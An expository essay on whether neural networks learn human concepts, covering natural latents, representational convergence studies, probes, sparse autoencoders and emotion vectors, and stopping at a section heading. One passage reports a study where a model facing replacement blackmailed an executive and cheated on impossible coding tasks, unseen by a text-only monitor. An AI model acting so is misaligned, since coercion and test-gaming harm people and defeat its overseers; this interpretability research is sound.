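Suppose two people each hold a slip of paper with a random 0 or 1 on it, and Alice's latent is whether the slips match. Seeing one slip leaves the full bit of uncertainty about whether they match. Mediation also fails, because once you know whether the slips match, you can work out either slip from the other. Bob makes exactly the same predictions as Alice without a latent, by treating the slips as two independent coin flips. He could work out whether they match if asked, but nothing in his model corresponds to "match".

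A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, so you can't tell whether it is honest from the statement or the belief alone. Honesty may still be redundant across larger pieces of evidence, meaning that each piece is enough to judge it by. For example, a habitual liar might contradict themselves in each of several conversations. The size of the pieces matters for physical things too. A single carbon atom could belong to a dog or a cat, but the DNA from one cell or a glimpse of the head is enough to tell them apart.

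Even where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees less than an engineer needs. It covers only models that agree with Alice's predictions about the two parts and whose latent mediates between them, and it puts no limit on how complicated the function from $\Lambda_B$ to $\Lambda_A$ can be. For example, if a network's activations include a copy of $X_1$, the copy mediates, and Alice's latent is a function of the copy because it is a function of the raw input $X_1$. So the theorem guarantees that the information in Alice's latent is present in the network's latent, but not that the network has a tidy variable for the term or uses one.

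Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect a system to represent a natural latent. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep it and drop the rest. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that must cope with losing any single input will tend to track it. They offer both reasons as intuitions and have not proved either.

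Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is much stronger than the theorem. The hypothesis is that the world contains many such latents, that most everyday human concepts are among them, and that a wide range of minds will therefore learn roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell support it by pointing out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have found most of the candidate meanings before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different neural networks represent the world in similar ways.

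### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Much of that evidence goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The paper gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

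Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. Under idealised conditions, such a network $f$ ends up with

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

In this equation, the similarity between a network's representations of two observations depends only on how often the observations occur together. If every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together as often as their captions do. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same pattern of similarities.

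To test this, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the $k = 10$ others that a vision model represents most similarly, did the same for the captions in a language model, and counted the overlap. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two sets of neighbours of item $i$, the score for $n$ items is

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{|A_1 \cap B_1| + |A_2 \cap B_2| + \dots + |A_n \cap B_n|}{nk}$$

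The mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for two unrelated models. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores when compared with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike.

The highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that means strong or weak agreement. Two models would be expected to get about the same score if they sorted the 1,024 items into the same 16 groups of 64 and agreed on nothing else. Each model would pick an item's ten neighbours from the 63 others in its group, so the expected score would be 10/63, or about 0.16.

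Huh and colleagues also gave counterexamples to their hypothesis. No photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption loses most of the detail in a picture, so the one-to-one condition fails. In their one direct comparison with people, the layout of colours that language models learn from text resembled the layout of human colour perception, as did one computed from which colours occur together in photographs. Most later work compares models only with each other, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models share human concepts.

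### What survived the tests of 2026

The main alternative to counting neighbours is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Write the activations of two networks as tables $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and every column shifted to have mean zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The numerator adds up the squared covariance between every dimension of one network's activations and every dimension of the other's. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this makes large networks look alike when they are not. Two unrelated dimensions always have some small covariance by chance, and wide networks have many dimensions. Depth also inflates the score, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more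 pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and recomputing the best match many times, then counting only the part of the real score that exceeded the shuffled scores. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall shape of the space, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

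*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows how misleading uncorrected CKA can be. On 800 reasoning problems, language models with random, untrained weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones had only 0.612. Claims of convergence that rest on uncorrected CKA are therefore suspect, including some of the paper's own. Its most interesting comparison is less affected because it is between stages of the same networks. The average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a model's activations begin to indicate whether it will answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. Models may represent a problem in similar ways at first and then process it differently.

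You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, disagree with the Aristotelian reading. They joined up all the items with the shortest possible set of links, which describes the space as a whole, and counted how many links two models have in common. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, this score rose and fell almost exactly with the nearest-neighbour score (a rank correlation of 0.97). So the agreement is not only local. What the models don't share is distances. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight

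$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. At $\tau = 1$ more than 80% of the agreement remained, but at $\tau = 0.01$ only 5.8% of the neighbour score and 5.5% of the link score did. Some of that fall is built in, since at $\tau = 0.01$ a 5% difference in length already reduces a link's weight to less than 1%. More tellingly, larger models stopped having much of an advantage. Two networks may both represent a bare hand as more like a gloved hand than like a wrench without agreeing on how much more. A threshold that someone tunes for "hand" on one network will probably need tuning again on the next.

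*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging result for the original hypothesis. As the collection from which the neighbours come grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score between a vision and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

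This fall overstates the loss of agreement, because matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test. In the toy model with equal groups, 0.135 corresponds to agreement on about 14 groups and 0.008 to about 12,000, although Koepke and colleagues found that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates. Their stronger evidence is that pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept much more of their agreement in the same enlarged collections. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail does not explain the whole gap. The trend with ability also flattened when they added recent language models and measured ability with reasoning tests.

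The difference matters for a robot arm because the rule is written in words and the network processes images. Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that "vehicle" and probably "hand" will carry over between words and images, but give much less reason to expect the same of the distinction between a hand and a realistic mannequin hand. Gröger's and You's teams both used the original 1,024 items, so their results provide little evidence about such fine distinctions.

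None of these scores can show whether two models share a particular concept. Suppose two models perfectly separate 512 pictures with tanks from 512 without, but arrange the pictures within each group in unrelated ways. They share the concept "tank", but their expected nearest-neighbour score is 10/511, or about 0.02. Two models with a high score could also disagree about a few dozen unusual cases, which may be the ones a specification is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that alignment scores may reflect spurious correlations, and that establishing what a representation represents requires analysing what it does in the whole system.

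### Shared data and human scales

When models do agree, the reason may be how people record the world rather than how the world is structured. People photograph things that interest them, with cameras built for the wavelengths human eyes can see, and they write about the same things. A vision model and a language model that both learn "car" may have learned how people photograph and describe cars. On this view, models converge because they learn from the same people at the same scale, and a model trained on different data would form different concepts.

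The overlap in data is large. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that the developers of GPT, Llama and PaLM all used text from Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, as well as Wikipedia and books. To test whether overlap causes representational similarity, Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks and varied how much the two networks in each pair had in common. In one experiment, both networks saw identical pictures, each with a shape, a digit and a colour. In one pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, while other pairs shared one or more of these tasks.

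Sharing more data or more tasks made the networks more alike. The mutual information between the amount of overlap and the networks' CKA was 0.360 for data alone, 0.566 for tasks alone and 0.747 for both together. These figures come from different datasets, so the ranking is rough. The networks were also small and shared an architecture, and the CKA was uncorrected, although width and depth cannot explain differences between networks of the same size. Huh and colleagues predicted that shared tasks would cause convergence, so the effect of tasks fits their argument as well as the rival one. The two arguments differ over whether the tasks come from the world or from us.

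Physics and chemistry offer a better test, because the properties of molecules do not depend on what people choose to photograph. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models receive a molecule as a string of letters and others as a set of atoms in space, yet their representations agreed more closely than those of the best pairs of language and vision models had. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. This is what we would expect under the natural abstraction hypothesis.

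But Edamadaka and colleagues also found that training data shaped a model's representations more than its architecture did, and most of the models that use atomic positions had trained on the same collection of materials. When given molecules unlike anything in that collection, nearly all of these models produced similar representations that contained little information, because they had failed to tell the molecules apart. Usama and Chang found that language models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, except in mathematics. High agreement on unfamiliar inputs may therefore be a sign that the models have failed in the same way.

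Convergence between models' representations could matter most for learned world models, because proving a controller safe with one requires knowing what its variables mean. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) presents evidence that models trained to predict the same environment develop similar representations, within limits that depend on their architecture. The shared variables may still differ from those a physicist would use, because a network can predict well with a different model of the physics.

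### Temperature, dog and fairness

The two explanations lead to different expectations for different kinds of term.

| Term | If concepts follow the structure of the world | If concepts follow shared human data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Any model that predicts gases or liquids well will have it | Models of matter at our scale will have it, but a model of a few atoms may not |
| Dog | Most models that deal with animals will have it, because many separate clues each reveal it | Models trained on human pictures and text will have it, but a model trained only on satellite images may not |
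| Fairness | No guarantee, unless people's judgements agree closely enough to form a latent of their own | Language models will have a mixture of the meanings in their text, with different boundaries for different communities |

Temperature is the strongest case, but it still depends on a choice of scale. A region of gas must contain many molecules to determine the temperature, just as half of a sequence of coin flips must contain many flips to determine the coin's bias. Temperature is therefore not a useful concept for a model that only receives data on three atoms at a time.

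Fairness fails the redundancy test in the same way as the two slips of paper. One worker's payslip does not show whether the pay is fair, because that also depends on other people's pay and work. A model can still learn a standard of fairness, since people constantly write down their judgements about it, and may well learn the same standard from either of two large samples of one community's text. But that latent is what the community calls fair. If the writer of the specification meant something else, the model can share the community's concept perfectly and still get the specification wrong.

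"Hurt" falls between "dog" and "fairness" in how likely a model is to share the concept. A worker's face, voice and medical record each give some evidence of an injury, so a model of people should learn something close to "hurt". By the same argument, it should also learn "complains of being hurt", which can be inferred separately from much of the same evidence and differs only for people who keep quiet. So even with good reason to expect a model to represent "hurt", we can't assume that the first candidate we find is the right one. Models may also have useful concepts for which people have no word, and some of those could resemble "hurt" too.

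Both explanations predict that today's language models will have concepts matching most everyday terms, because these models learn from enormous amounts of human text. The explanations make different predictions about models that learn mainly from simulations, instruments or each other's output. If an engineer can't find "temperature" in a good model of a boiler, the search method is probably at fault. But if an engineer can't find "fair" in a model that has learned only from payroll records, the model may not have that concept.

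## Finding a concept inside a network

An engineer who has good reason to expect a concept in a network still has to locate it. With labelled examples, the engineer can fit a linear probe or compare average activations. Without labels, they can train a sparse autoencoder and search its dictionary. If they control the network's training, they can decide in advance where the concept will go.

### Linear probes

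Most of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, as Barez and colleagues state it, every activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present in input $x$. The weak form is that only some concepts are represented this way. If "hand" is one of them, the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how strongly the network represents a hand, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation should make the network behave more as if the input contained one.

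A linear probe estimates such a direction from labels. It predicts a property as $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$. For a numerical property, researchers often choose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. For a yes-or-no property such as "there is a hand", logistic regression turns $w^\top h + b$ into a probability instead.

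Probes need many labelled examples. A probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, so it can usually fit any labels on 4,000 examples perfectly, even random ones. The penalty reduces this overfitting, and a held-out test set reveals it. The data for Gurnee and Tegmark's well-known 2024 probes for locations and dates included 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) refitted these probes to Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. The refitted probes explained 87% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out places and 78% in the death dates of held-out people.

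Those held-out places came from the same countries as the training places. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, the predictions for that continent were worse than always guessing the average coordinates. A probe for "hand" fitted only to bare hands could fail on gloves in the same way.

### Differences of average activations

A simpler method is to average the activations over a set $P$ of examples with the concept and subtract the average over a set $N$ without it:

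$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

This method involves no fitting, so it can work with far fewer examples. For instance, Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for pain in 25 language models from 200 sentences, half of which described pain.

A probe and a difference of averages can give different directions for the same data, and the probe can be better for detecting a concept while the difference of averages is better for steering. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $(c + n,\ n)$, where $c$ is 1 if there is a hand in the picture and 0 if not, and $n$ is random variation in the lighting. The best probe is $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first leaves $c$. The difference of averages is $(1, 0)$, because the lighting averages out. It gives a noisier reading of $c$, but it is the right vector to add to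 imitate a hand, because a real hand changes only the first number. Adding $(1, -1)$ would change the lighting too.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods find only concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into parts without any labels. It is based on the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions. A space of 4,608 dimensions can hold only 4,608 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.015, so concepts can share the space with little interference as long as few are present at once.

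The autoencoder has an encoder $E$, which turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z = E(h)$, and a dictionary $D$, whose columns are directions. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation from the dictionary. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Making every entry small and every column of $D$ long would lower the second term without setting more entries to zero, so developers usually fix the columns at length one.

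The training needs no labels, but it needs activations from a large body of text or images. Someone then has to find the entry for "hand", for example by checking which entries best separate a small set of labelled pictures. The best match may cover the human concept only partly, and the network may not depend on it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports entries in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that responded strongly to particular names when the task was to complete sentences with the right name. Removing fifteen of these entries at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts.

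An autoencoder is most useful when the engineer does not know which concepts to expect. A search for "hurt" could turn up separate entries for injury, complaints and insults, whereas a probe would merge any of these that shared a label.

### Building the concept in

The engineer can avoid the search by training the network to put the concept in a known place. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and then computes its output from that list alone, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. Training can penalise errors in both:

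$$\mathrm{error}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{error}(\hat{c}, c)$$

For the robot arm, $g$ might output "hand near blade" and "person moving", and $f$ would output "continue" or "stop". The drawback is that such models need labels for every concept throughout the training data (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025, *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*).

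Their alternative needs very few labels. Before training, the engineer chooses a direction $\hat{v}$ for the concept. Training then adds a penalty for each labelled example,

$$1 - \hat{z}^\top \hat{v}$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the activation scaled to length one. The penalty is zero when the activation points along $\hat{v}$ and 2 when it points the opposite way. A further penalty keeps the activations of different examples from crowding together.

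Fraser and Wielopolski tested this on small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and rebuild it. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples had the label "red", but all 60 training runs of the four-number networks arranged the colours as planned. In the network they selected, removing the red component from the activations raised the error for pure red from 0.00 to 0.28, about the error expected if the network produced grey. The errors for lime, cyan and purple stayed at 0.00.

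Permanently deleting the weights for the red dimension worked less well, because it also ruined cyan, the opposite of red. The labels had put red on that dimension without keeping other colours off it. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this in a five-number version by adding penalties that pushed all examples away from the dimension, so that only the labels kept red there.

These networks have only a few dozen units, and "red" is already one of their inputs, so the results are weak evidence about anchoring "hurt" in a large language model. Anchoring also doesn't correct errors in the labels.

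| Method | What it needs | When to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Many labelled examples | The term is a number, or accurate detection matters most | It fits a pattern that holds only in the training examples |
| Difference of averages | Fewer examples, with well-chosen contrasts | Labels are scarce, or the engineer also wants to steer | It includes everything else that differs between the two sets |
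| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations, then a search | Nobody knows which concepts to expect | No entry matches the term |
| Concept bottleneck | Labels for every concept throughout training | The engineer controls training and can list the concepts | The list leaves out something the task needs |
| Concept anchoring | A few labels, but during training | A few concepts matter enough to plan for | Evidence comes only from tiny networks |

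### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts do not fit on a line. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Projecting each day onto the direction towards Sunday gives 1 for Sunday, 0.62 for both Monday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Wednesday and Thursday. A probe with a threshold of 0.8 can still detect Sundays, but telling Monday from Saturday takes a second direction. Steering Thursday towards Sunday by adding Sunday's vector also fails, because the result lies exactly halfway between the directions of Friday and Saturday, and less than half as far from the centre as any day.

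Barez and colleagues list several studies from 2025 and 2026 that found representations of this kind, including curved surfaces and features spread over several interacting subspaces. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines whether autoencoders can recover concepts that lie on such curves, and notes that curvature alone does not make autoencoders useless. An autoencoder might, for example, give each day its own entry. Each entry would then look like an ordinary concept, and the dictionary would not record that the days form a circle.

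Anchoring can allow for this by reserving several dimensions $\mathcal{D}_c$ for a concept and penalising labelled examples only for what falls outside them:

$$\sum_{i \notin \mathcal{D}_c} \hat{z}_i^2$$

In the colour networks, Fraser and Wielopolski reserved two dimensions for vivid colours in this way, and the hues formed a colour wheel.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

A specification might say that a chatbot should not cut corners under pressure. To monitor this from inside the network, a developer could look for a representation of "desperate". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched for representations of this and 170 other emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tested what they found unusually thoroughly. They found the representations by taking a difference of averages, in four steps.

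1. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of the 171 words, or 205,200 stories if it completed every combination. In each story a character felt the emotion, but the prompt prohibited the word itself and its direct synonyms.
2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
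3. They averaged these results over all the stories for an emotion $e$ to get $\bar{h}_e$, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. This removes what the stories have in common, such as being fiction.
4. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions $p_1, \dots, p_k$ along which these varied most, taking enough of them to account for half the variance. They removed these directions from each emotion's vector, since anything that varies a lot in neutral text probably isn't emotion.

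Together, the last two steps give

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}, \qquad v'_e = v_e - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_e^\top p_j)\, p_j$$

Most of the results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The researchers first tried the vectors on twelve prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone whose dog died that morning. The matching vectors generally stood out, although all twelve prompts also activated the "loving" vector, perhaps because the model was preparing a kind reply.

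They then changed the emotion while keeping the words almost the same. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of "terrified" in the later layers. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector must respond to the danger of the dose, not just the user's tone.

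For the third check, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders. From the choices they calculated Elo scores, which rank the activities by the model's preferences the way chess ratings rank players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Scores tended to rise with activation of "blissful" ($r = 0.71$) and fall with activation of "hostile" ($r = -0.74$).

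To test whether the vectors affect these choices, the researchers added them to the activations at the words describing half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlation ($r = 0.85$).

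Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to 0%. "Desperate" also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks. In one example, what it wrote showed no visible sign of emotion, so a monitor that only read the text would have missed the desperation.

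### Comparison with human ratings

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which their 171 vectors differ most. The main direction ran from fear to joy, and the next separated calm, reflective states from playful or angry ones. For 45 of the words, they could compare these directions with ratings from a study of people. The correlation was 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

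In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.67, and with only 45 words, their differences from Claude's could easily be due to chance. However, the arousal result depended on using all 171 words and a late layer, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

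Hollowell also measured how much of this structure exists before the network processes anything, by averaging the starting lists of numbers for the tokens in each story. The correlation was already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal, so much of the agreement on valence comes from which words appear in the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues expected something like this and treat the geometry as a sanity check. Like the similarity scores for pairs of networks, the geometry cannot show whether any single concept matches.

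### What "emotion" means here

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people's that depend on these internal representations. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. Human emotions involve a body and usually last a while, whereas the vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the next stretch of text. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story.

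For the rule about pressure, this means that an alarm on the "desperate" vector would also go off when a desperate user writes in. Even if the developer checked only the assistant's own turns, the alarm could go off when the assistant is writing a story about somebody desperate.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation of a lasting emotional state that belongs to one character. They trained a logistic regression probe on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or did not mention their emotions. When characters hid their emotions, the probe identified the correct emotion from 15 options 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

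### Labels, layers and confounds

Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories that defined its own emotion vectors. The vector for "desperate" therefore shows how the model represents what it treats as desperate, which may not be what the specification's writer means. Sofroniew and colleagues checked the stories by reading a sample of ten for each of thirty emotions. Hollowell had Sonnet 4.5 write a new set for the Gemma experiment and judged that 298 of 300 clearly showed the intended emotion, but nobody else rated them. For another replication, Barenholtz used stories from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the same prompt less well. That project had to discard 493 of 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion. Someone who needs a counterpart for "hurt" should have people label at least some of the examples, preferably including people the rule is meant to protect.

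The choice of layer can reverse a result. In Claude's early layers, an emotion's vector activates similarly for "feeling" and "not feeling" that emotion, and only later layers separate the two. In Gemma, the correlation between the second main direction and human ratings of arousal was 0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. Gemma has 46 layers, and trying them all and reporting the best tends to overstate the match. Hollowell fixed layer 31 in advance because it is two-thirds of the way through the network. Barenholtz chose layers for the place and date probes using data separate from the test set.

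A story that never names an emotion can still contain words associated with it. For example, vocabulary alone can suggest "desperate" in a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest. To measure this effect, Barenholtz replaced the network with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Averaging these vectors over a story ignores word order and context. Yet these averages were enough to identify the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with about 8% by guessing. A probe's success on stories that never name the emotion is therefore weak evidence that the network represents a concept beyond vocabulary. The Tylenol test is stronger evidence because the vocabulary hardly changes, and the steering experiments are also stronger evidence. A static-vector baseline takes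 little compute, and anyone who reports a new probe for a term in a specification should run one.

Monitoring single tokens introduces another confound. Hollowell ran Gemma's emotion vectors over 47,274 documents and found the token where each vector was strongest. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numbers came from placeholders like "NAME_1" that had replaced people's names. The surrounding passages usually did express the matching emotion, so a monitor should average over a passage rather than raise an alarm at one token.

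Finally, a difference of averages depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. Tagliabue and colleagues first computed a pain vector by subtracting the average of a control set that included frightening sentences. This removed part of whatever pain and fear have in common, so the vector seemed almost unrelated to fear, with a cosine of 0.12. When they subtracted a neutral baseline instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. The controls should include fear if the aim is to tell an injured worker from a frightened one, but the resulting vector is then not evidence that the model represents pain and fear separately.

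## Checking whether the model's concept covers the same cases

A search for "hand" may turn up a probe or dictionary entry whose most strongly activating pictures all show hands. The probe or entry could still miss every hand in a glove, and an engineer who looked only at those pictures would not notice. To find such misses, the engineer has to compare the cases that people call hands with the cases on which the probe or entry is active.

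### Two sets and the cases in dispute

Call the human set $C$ and the candidate's set $N$. Two fractions describe how well they match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Precision is low if the candidate includes things that aren't hands, and recall is low if it leaves hands out. Researchers often combine the two into one score, which is 1 only if the sets are identical:

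$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|N \cap C|}{|N| + |C|}$$

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a small example. One unit in a network is active on pictures of pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table compares the unit with four terms. Its last column is the number of pictures in both sets divided by the number in either. (The paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall", because it asks how well the term predicts the unit.)

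| Term | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Perhaps the most common check is to look through the pictures that activate the unit most, but this measures only precision. It gives "animal" a perfect score, although the unit doesn't respond to half the animals. Recall alone gives perfect scores to "dog" and to "cat", although the unit responds to both.

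Accuracy, the share of cases on which the two sets agree, is misleading when the term applies to few cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a hand, and the candidate is active on all of those and on 100 others. Half the pictures it is active on show no hand, yet its accuracy is 99%, because most pictures are in neither set. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scores. One test deleted a random half of the correct labels, and the other added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones. A useful score should fall in both tests. After the deletions, accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of the units. Five scores passed both tests: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

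Even these scores treat all disputed cases, those in one set but not the other, alike. Given 100 hands, one candidate might match all 100 plus 25 mannequin hands, while another matches 80 and misses 20 hands in gloves. Both have an F1 of 0.89, but the first would stop the robot arm unnecessarily, and the second would let it crush a gloved hand. So someone has to look at the disputed cases themselves.

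### Twenty-six letters

First letters are an easy concept to test because nobody disputes which words start with "b". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for all 26 letters in 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They used the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. For each letter, from the dictionary entries active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, they chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They made this choice using 80% of the tokens and measured the match on the rest.

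That made 936 pairs of autoencoder and letter, and only 5% of them matched. The standard was fairly loose, requiring the entry to cover at least 70% of the letter's tokens and at least 70% of the entry's tokens to start with the letter. In 55% of pairs, the entry held nearly all of the letter's tokens (median recall 0.97) but was 2.7 times as large as the letter's token set, which implies a precision of roughly 0.36. In most of the remaining pairs, either the entry also held all of another letter's tokens or no suitable entry existed.

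Zhang and colleagues describe the learned concept as roughly "the letter near the start". The extra tokens in the entry for "b" included "getBean" and "listBox". Depending on the letter, the entry held between 25% and 90% of the tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of the tokens with it in neither place. The tokens that the entries missed were mostly from other languages. For example, the entry for "b" left out Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-", so a rule that relied on it would work worse in Indonesian.

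When Zhang and colleagues chose the entry with the best F1 instead of the smallest entry, the share of matches was still 5%, so choosing the smallest entry did not cause the mismatch.

Common checks made the entries look much better than this. One check passes a pair if its entry contains no other whole concept, and 61% of the pairs passed. But an entry can include many stray tokens without containing most of any other letter. Of the 570 pairs that passed, only 50 had a precision of at least 0.7.

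Another check is to describe the entry in words and try the description on new examples. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a rule for each entry from 30 tokens inside it and 30 outside. The rule for one "b" entry scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The held-out sample contained a fixed number of tokens from inside and outside the entry, whereas most of the vocabulary is outside it.

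Suppose, for example, that an entry holds 5,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule accepts 90% of the tokens inside it and 10% of those outside. On a sample of 100 tokens from each group, the rule accepts 90 correct tokens and 10 wrong ones, so its F1 is 0.9. On the full vocabulary, it accepts 4,500 correct tokens and 9,500 wrong ones, so its F1 drops to 0.47. Similarly, a counterpart for "hand" could score very well on a balanced test set and still raise frequent false alarms in a factory where hands are rarely in view.

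A linear probe on the same activations identified the correct first letter for 95.8% of test tokens, so Gemma represents first letters more accurately than these entries suggest. An engineer who finds no matching entry should therefore fit a probe before concluding that the model lacks the concept. Combining entries can also help. Zhang and colleagues counted a picture as a match only if several entries were active at once. Using five entries instead of one raised the F1 for "tench", a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. A linear classifier on the original activations reached about 0.998, but on the same data used to fit it.

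### Correct sums from wrong digits

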